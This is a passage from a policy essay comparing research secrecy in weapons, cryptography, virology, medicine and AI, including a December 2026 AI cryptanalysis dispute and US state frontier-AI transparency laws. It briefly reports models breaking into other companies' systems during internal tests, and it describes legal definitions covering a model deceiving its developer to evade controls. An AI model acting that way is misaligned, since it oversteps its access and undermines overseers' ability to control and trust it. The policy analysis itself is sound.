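The American bomb project is probably the best example of a closed project advancing quickly. The US Army took it over in 1942, and the first test was in July 1945. But it drew on a great deal of published research from the start. Weart's list of the published discoveries behind the bomb includes work from France, Italy, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the United States. According to Smyth, the early push for secrecy and government money came largely from a small group of physicists born abroad, including Szilard and Fermi, because American-born physicists were so unused to thinking about weapons.

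The project also exchanged findings with Britain, where physicists were more optimistic about a bomb. President Roosevelt agreed to a complete interchange of information in 1941. An American review committee wrote its report before seeing the British one, so the two reports served as independent checks on each other.

The army tried to limit each Manhattan Project worker to what he or she needed to know. But at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings where they could discuss each other's problems. The project also depended on a large increase in funding, from about $300,000 approved for 16 uranium projects by November 1941 to a final bill of about $2 billion. Like China's Project 523, it shows that a large, well-funded network can get from known science to a working product without publishing, but not that the same network could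 have discovered fission by itself.

The atomic bomb project stayed secret from the public until August 1945, but not from the Soviet Union. *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (Visgin, 1992) describes a channel that carried information from Los Alamos to the main Soviet laboratory. In October 1944, the Soviet security chief reported in *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)* (Merkulov, 1944) that his agents were still trying to get more detail. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet bomb would have taken a year or two longer without spying.

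### Eleven thousand secret inventions

Fission was only one of the subjects the US government kept secret. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* explains that in 1940 Congress renewed a law from the First World War that let the patent office withhold a patent if publishing it might endanger the country. By 1945 the office had issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders. An inventor who received one couldn't tell anyone about the invention or apply for a patent abroad. The office lifted the orders all at once at the end of the war.

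*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) found that the policy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but that it also made inventions harder to sell and reduced later work that built on them. Companies that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and were still doing so in 1960, fifteen years after the orders ended. Some may have stopped working in those fields, and others may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but in both cases outsiders had less to learn from.

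The length of the secrecy seems to have mattered. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019) draws on an earlier version of Gross's paper, which compared secret patents filed in 1945 with those filed in 1940. An invention from 1940 might have stayed hidden for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. The difference in citations fits the idea that long secrecy makes an invention less useful to others, although inventions from 1945 could also have been more useful for other reasons.

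Gross's study shows that secrecy harmed research, but it can't show whether the harm was justified. Keeping a radar design out of an enemy's hands for three years could easily justify a 15 per cent loss of later citations. The harm that continued until 1960 is harder to justify, because by then the government had long since stopped keeping the inventions secret.

### Codes that people discovered twice

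Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Anyone can lock a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient can unlock it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another, Malcolm Williamson, found a different one in 1974. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but published nothing. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA after their initials.

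GCHQ kept its role secret for 27 years, until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. But only GCHQ and the Americans had the two practical methods for much less time, about four years for one and two years for the other, and GCHQ made little use of them in that time. The published versions later protected shopping, banking and private messages on the internet. If nobody outside had rediscovered the methods, keeping them secret would have done great harm.

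Other cryptographic secrets lasted longer. By 1974 IBM researchers knew of a powerful, general attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They designed a new American standard cipher to resist it and, at the NSA's request, kept their reasons secret. Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack about 16 years later. In the meantime the standard was safe from the attack, but designers elsewhere who didn't know about it produced ciphers that were easy to break.

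We can't work out an average from cases like these, because we can't count the secrets that nobody has rediscovered or revealed. But the cases suggest that an idea is harder to contain when many capable people are working on the same problem. Few people outside government did serious cryptography in 1974, but many more do today, and they have AI to help them.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

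The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December had been secret for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that since the summer the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been telling the US government that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal this work, and partly for that reason the Trump administration asked the labs to pause it, though it isn't clear that all of them did.

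The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

The government did warn the public. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also withstand quantum computers. Three days later, the companies said that the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. The NSA had briefed Britain's cyber security agency, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

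One approach is to tell people what to do without telling them why. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes one problem with this. Nobody would say which encryption standards were affected, or whether the flaws weakened them or broke them completely, so people online spread rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Without those details, a company that has to replace its encryption also can't judge which of its systems to fix first.

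Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a threat to systems in use, and welcomes closer coordination between labs, security agencies and academic cryptographers. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would leave everyone less sure of what is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar case in their joint statement, saying that they test what their models can do before releasing them and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

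The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because people were already choosing new cryptographic methods and could drop any that failed. A method is much easier to drop when few people use it yet, as with the one that Anthropic openly attacked that month, than when it already protects billions of messages.

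A pause in research has one advantage over careful disclosure, because a spy can't steal a result that nobody has produced. Stopping could gain some time if American labs are far ahead, but if other labs are close behind, it mostly means that defenders learn about the weaknesses later than attackers do.

The time gained by keeping an encryption weakness secret is only useful if people use it to replace the vulnerable methods. If a hostile group has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the same weakness, its chance of finding it is about 26 per cent within six months and about 60 per cent within 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own encryption by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, but many organisations will be slower. New encryption also can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded and is storing until it can read them, so the weakness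 has to stay secret for as long as the contents of those messages matter.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The scientists wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic, but critics feared that their papers would help somebody cause one.

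That December a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January leading flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. But in March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

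The board had better information by then. The revised papers made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many people had believed. The results could also help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. Another flaw in the original plan was that the government couldn't find a workable way to share the details only with the scientists and officials who needed them. It was also late to start keeping the work secret, because Fouchier had described it at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers, editors and colleagues had read the papers.

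The full papers appeared about nine months after that conference. Nobody is known to have used them to cause harm, but that is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because such an attack would be rare and difficult even with instructions. The delay gave experts time to argue, and the pause held up research that might have helped prepare for a pandemic.

US policy has since focused more on whether to do such experiments at all. The government stopped funding some of them in 2014, and in 2017 it began reviewing each proposal instead. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials wrote stricter rules. Reviewing an experiment before it starts avoids having to hide a result that dozens of people have seen. But the reviewers have to guess what the experiment will find, and they may block one that would have been useful.

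### When does publishing help defenders?

People who discover flaws in software have argued for decades about publishing them. Many now tell the software's maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. Suppose attackers would find a flaw on their own in six months, and the maker needs one month to fix it and get the new version to users. If the discoverer publishes today, users are exposed for a month, but if the discoverer tells only the maker and publishes a month later, users may never be exposed.

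If the fix takes two years, telling the maker first still helps, but users are exposed for 18 months after attackers find the flaw, compared with 24 months if it is published today. When a defence takes longer, any form of disclosure protects users less, and it matters more whether attackers would have found the flaw on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general framework. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they have the skill to use it. On the other side, they ask how many people would work on a defence after publication, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it could spread to everyone who needs it. The answers differ a lot between fields. Here are some rough ones:

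| | Would attackers find it anyway? | Is there a good defence? | How quickly can it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one program | Often | Usually, a corrected version | Days to months |
| A weakness in common encryption | Probably, in time | Yes, a sound replacement | Years |
| A way to make a virus spread more easily | Few could | Perhaps a vaccine | Months to years |
| A way for AI to write convincing lies | Often | Only partly | Slowly |

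Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about publication from computer security, where openness often favours defenders. A developer can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight. Nobody can fix people's immune systems that quickly, or their tendency to believe a well-written lie. AI researchers therefore can't assume that publishing will help defenders more than attackers, and have to consider each kind of finding separately.

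This doesn't mean that AI findings usually favour attackers. If a researcher discovers a way to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, the company that runs it can often block the trick within days, much as it would fix an ordinary software flaw. A method that makes every model better at planning attacks is closer to the virus, because there is no single flaw to fix.

### Looking back at GPT-2

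In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers.

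The secret lasted about six months. In August two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had described its method well enough for them to follow, and had withheld mainly the finished weights. A spammer with less skill might not have managed it, but a government easily could have.

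When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some people had accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. In hindsight, GPT-2 was much too weak to do the harm OpenAI feared, and withholding it for nine months probably prevented very little. Releasing the full model also added little risk. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated its writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility on average, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public.

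But OpenAI didn't have that information in February. Its mistake, if it was one, delayed other researchers' access to the full model by a few months, and they could mostly study smaller versions instead. Staged release would have been more valuable if the model had turned out to be dangerous, because OpenAI could have stopped after any of the first three releases.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

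OpenAI could not take back the last set of weights once it had published them. A developer can remove the file from its website, but anyone who has downloaded it can keep using and sharing their copy. Even giving weights only to approved researchers is risky, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed.

If customers discover that a model will help them break into hospital computers, a company that has kept the weights private can block such requests, close the accounts of people who make them, or withdraw the model. If it has released the weights, it can still offer a safer version, but the people it is most worried about will keep the old one. They can also retrain the model to undo its safety training, often for far less than the model cost to build.

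Releasing a model by mistake is therefore worse than withholding one by mistake, because the developer can't undo a release. It can still release a withheld model later, though people will have missed out on the research and products they could have made in the meantime. This is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing its weights, and to release smaller versions first. It doesn't justify withholding every model, because most are not that dangerous, and another developer may well publish something just as capable four months later.

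## How good a guide is medical research to AI?

The argument from medicine to AI assumes that medicine advances because researchers exchange findings across institutions and countries, and that AI resembles medicine in the ways that make this exchange necessary. If both assumptions are true, an isolated AI lab or country would stall.

The history of medicine supports only a weaker version of the first premise. Exchanging ideas helped discoveries spread and helped others check them, but China developed artemisinin in secret, so isolation doesn't always stop a field. The argument can show at most that isolated AI research would slow down. It also applies mainly to researchers who are cut off from other people's work. Like closed AI labs, drug companies keep much of their own work secret while reading everyone else's, and they still produce new drugs.

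### What AI and medicine have in common

Medical and AI research both build on earlier results and depend on tacit knowledge. A company that can make a new molecule in the laboratory may still have trouble making it by the tonne, just as AI researchers can struggle to reproduce a model from a paper. Research also seems to benefit from large teams. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had more impact. But a large team can work inside a single company, so the study doesn't show that companies need to exchange findings.

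Companies pay for much of the research in both fields, and they have reasons to hide failures. The blood-testing company Theranos, worth $10 billion on paper in 2014, falsely claimed that its machine could test for hundreds of diseases with a few drops of blood. Salon (2022) recounts that the company collapsed not long after John Ioannidis criticised its "stealth" research, which no outside scientists had reviewed. According to the Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), Ioannidis later led the study of how much AI start-ups publish, partly because he wondered whether they followed the same pattern.

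Customers can check a chatbot's answers more easily than patients can check a blood test, but they would have trouble spotting a rare, dangerous flaw. Theranos is therefore a better warning about AI companies' safety claims than about their capability claims.

### Testing a drug and testing a model

Medical researchers often have to cooperate to find enough patients. Suppose a disease kills 10 per cent of patients and a new drug reduces that to 8 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A hospital that sees 200 suitable patients a year would need 32 years to recruit all 6,400, while 32 such hospitals could do it in one. Researchers may also need to repeat the trial elsewhere, because a drug can work better in one population than in another.

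An AI lab that wants to know whether a new method raises a model's score from 90 to 92 per cent needs roughly as many test questions as a medical trial would need patients to detect the same improvement, but it can run them in hours on its own chips. Training a large model takes much longer, though the lab can often try the method on a small one first. Judging by medicine, we would therefore overestimate how much isolation would slow AI, because hospitals need each other's patients even when they have no new ideas to exchange, and AI labs have no such need.

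Quick testing makes isolation more worrying for safety. A large drug trial involves many doctors outside the company, who may notice a problem before the drug goes on sale, whereas an AI company can train, test and release a model before any outsider has examined it. Quick tests also miss harms that take time to appear. For example, a chatbot might make people lonelier after six months of daily use, and the company will usually have the best data on this.

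Companies may also be looking for such harms at the wrong stage. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities, and found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on questions that arise before a model's release.

### Patents and trade secrets

A patent lets a drug company publish a discovery and still stop others from selling it, but Nur Ahmed observed that AI companies gain little from disclosure. One likely reason is that patents on AI methods are harder to enforce. A patent owner can find out what is in a rival's drug once it is on sale, but can't see which training methods a rival uses inside its own data centre.

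Patents don't make drug companies open from the start. Large companies usually file a patent on a compound as late as possible, for example just before human trials, according to The IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025). If the trials and approval take ten years, a company that files just before the trials will have ten of the patent's 20 years left to sell the drug, but one that files three years earlier will have only seven. Smaller companies and universities tend to file sooner, because a patent helps them attract investors.

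A patent has to explain how to make and use the invention, but it doesn't have to describe the hundreds of compounds that failed or how the chemists chose the one that worked. Even so, rivals can use the invention freely once the patent expires, whereas an AI company's trade secret has no expiry date.

This difference slows AI as a whole, though not the company that keeps the secret. Its effect on safety is mixed, because secrecy keeps a method from both careless developers and outside critics.

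### Chips, and AI that helps build AI

Universities and companies did roughly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s. In an article for MIT's business school about research by Ahmed and two colleagues, Eastwood writes that companies have since taken the lead because they have more computing power and data. University hospitals can run expensive drug trials with public money, but few universities could pay to train one of the largest AI models.

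A company with plenty of chips loses less by cutting itself off, because few outsiders can do comparable experiments, while a country with few chips loses more. The concentration of chips hurts safety by leaving fewer independent researchers able to check a company's results, but it also makes the companies easier for a regulator to find. Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

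AI also differs from medicine because a new model can help engineers build its successor, while a new malaria drug doesn't help chemists discover the next one. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, which suggests that this effect is already large. AI can help discover drugs as well, but researchers still have to wait to see whether patients recover. A closed AI lab may therefore be able to keep up its speed when a closed drug company can't.

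The same feature makes closure more dangerous. A drug harms nobody until someone takes it, so a regulator can wait until a company wants to give it to people. But an AI company can use an unreleased model in its own research, and in 2026 models broke into other companies' systems during internal tests. A regulator that waited until a model went on sale could act too late.

### What companies have to disclose

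Medicine has partly resolved the conflict between secrecy and safety by requiring two kinds of disclosure. Companies have to register many trials publicly, which helps outsiders notice missing results. They also have to give regulators confidential data before they can sell a drug.

Three US states have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The laws define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

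| | US drug approval | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Long established | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who gets confidential information | FDA | Office of Emergency Services | An office of the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and private auditors |
| What they get | Trial data and manufacturing details | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same summaries for the agency, fuller access for auditors |
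| Who decides what the public can't see | FDA | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Does the company need approval to release its product? | Yes | No | No | No |

The summaries of internal risks are normally due every three months. They improve on the drug model in one way, because they cover products that a company may never sell. But they give officials only the company's account of its evidence, whereas the FDA can examine the trial data.

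The rules on reporting accidents are also narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. An incident counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceives its developer to evade its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 would probably not have counted unless the models had deceived their developers.

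None of the laws creates a register of safety tests, so an AI company could run twelve tests and mention only nine without anyone noticing. When a drug company registers a trial and doesn't report it, outsiders can see that the results are missing. The published frameworks may help a little, though each company decides how specific its own framework is. If a framework commits a company to a particular test, outsiders can ask for the result, and in New York the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

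Companies also control what they leave out. All three laws let developers redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security. Developers in New York must describe and justify their redactions where possible, and keep the full version for five years (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In medicine, the regulator makes the final decision. US rules let the FDA decide which parts of a drug application become public (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). In Europe, companies must justify each proposed redaction, and the regulator can refuse it (Craven, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, 2026).

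### Secrets that a regulator can see

Drug regulation shows that a company can keep a secret from its rivals without keeping it from the government. Suppose a drug company buys an active ingredient from a supplier that makes it by a secret process. To approve the finished drug, the FDA needs to know how the supplier makes the ingredient. The FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* explains that the supplier can file the details with the agency, and the drug company can refer to that file in its application without reading it.

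A similar system could work for AI. A company that sells medical software may build it on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI without being able to see how the model was trained. The model's developer could file its training methods with a regulator, which could then judge the software without revealing the methods to anyone else. The developer would lose little of its lead if the regulator kept the file secure.

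Illinois comes closest to this arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI. Auditors will have a right to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. To prevent leaks, a developer can restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on its premises. The developer pays the auditors, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

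The audits have two important limits. They check whether a company has complied with the law's rules on its safety framework, not whether its models are safe. And the company gives the state a redacted copy of the report, so officials may know less than the private auditor. The law does protect any unredacted copy that reaches the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes get one.

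Still, a legal right to see the evidence is stronger than what outside reviewers have now. METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation for its study of the company's speed-up, and Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Other governments may follow Illinois. An earlier draft of California's law included a similar rule that would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organisations that audit AI companies.

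Medicine also shows what goes wrong when failures aren't made public. When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a letter explaining why. In a 2015 analysis, FDA researchers found that companies' public announcements left out 85 per cent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies didn't mention the request about 40 per cent of the time. The FDA said other companies then repeated the same mistakes, but it gave no figures and was promoting a new policy of publishing the letters.

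The FDA's first release under that policy contained less new information than the agency suggested. It published more than 200 letters in July 2025, but Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, pointed out that most were already public because the FDA had later approved the drugs. In September 2025 the agency added 89 previously unpublished letters about drugs that were still under review or that companies had withdrawn, and it promised to release new letters promptly. It removes trade secrets from the letters before publishing them.

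An AI regulator could do the same with failed safety tests, by publishing what went wrong but not how the company built the model. Rivals could then avoid a dangerous mistake without learning much about making their models more capable, except where the failure revealed a useful method.

### Using the same analogy to argue for closure

People who want AI research to be more closed can also appeal to medicine. Laboratories in the United States must register with the government before keeping certain dangerous microbes, and officials have restricted some experiments on viruses since the dispute over the H5N1 papers. If advanced AI is more like an engineered virus than a malaria drug, medical practice is a reason to restrict it.

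The comparison with medical research fits some AI research better than the rest. A new way to break encryption could be dangerous if misused, but a cheaper way to run a chatbot probably wouldn't be. Biologists can often separate dangerous work from ordinary work, since most flu research doesn't require making a virus that spreads more easily. This is harder for AI developers, because a model that gets better at fixing software may also get better at breaking into it.

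Rules on dangerous viruses also limit which experiments a laboratory can do, even if it never publishes the results. Corporate secrecy limits only what other people know, while a closed AI company continues its own research. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Xu's report that both published and secret AI research could speed up the development of harmful models. To follow the example of virus research, officials would have to review a dangerous training run before it started, even if the company planned to keep the model to itself.
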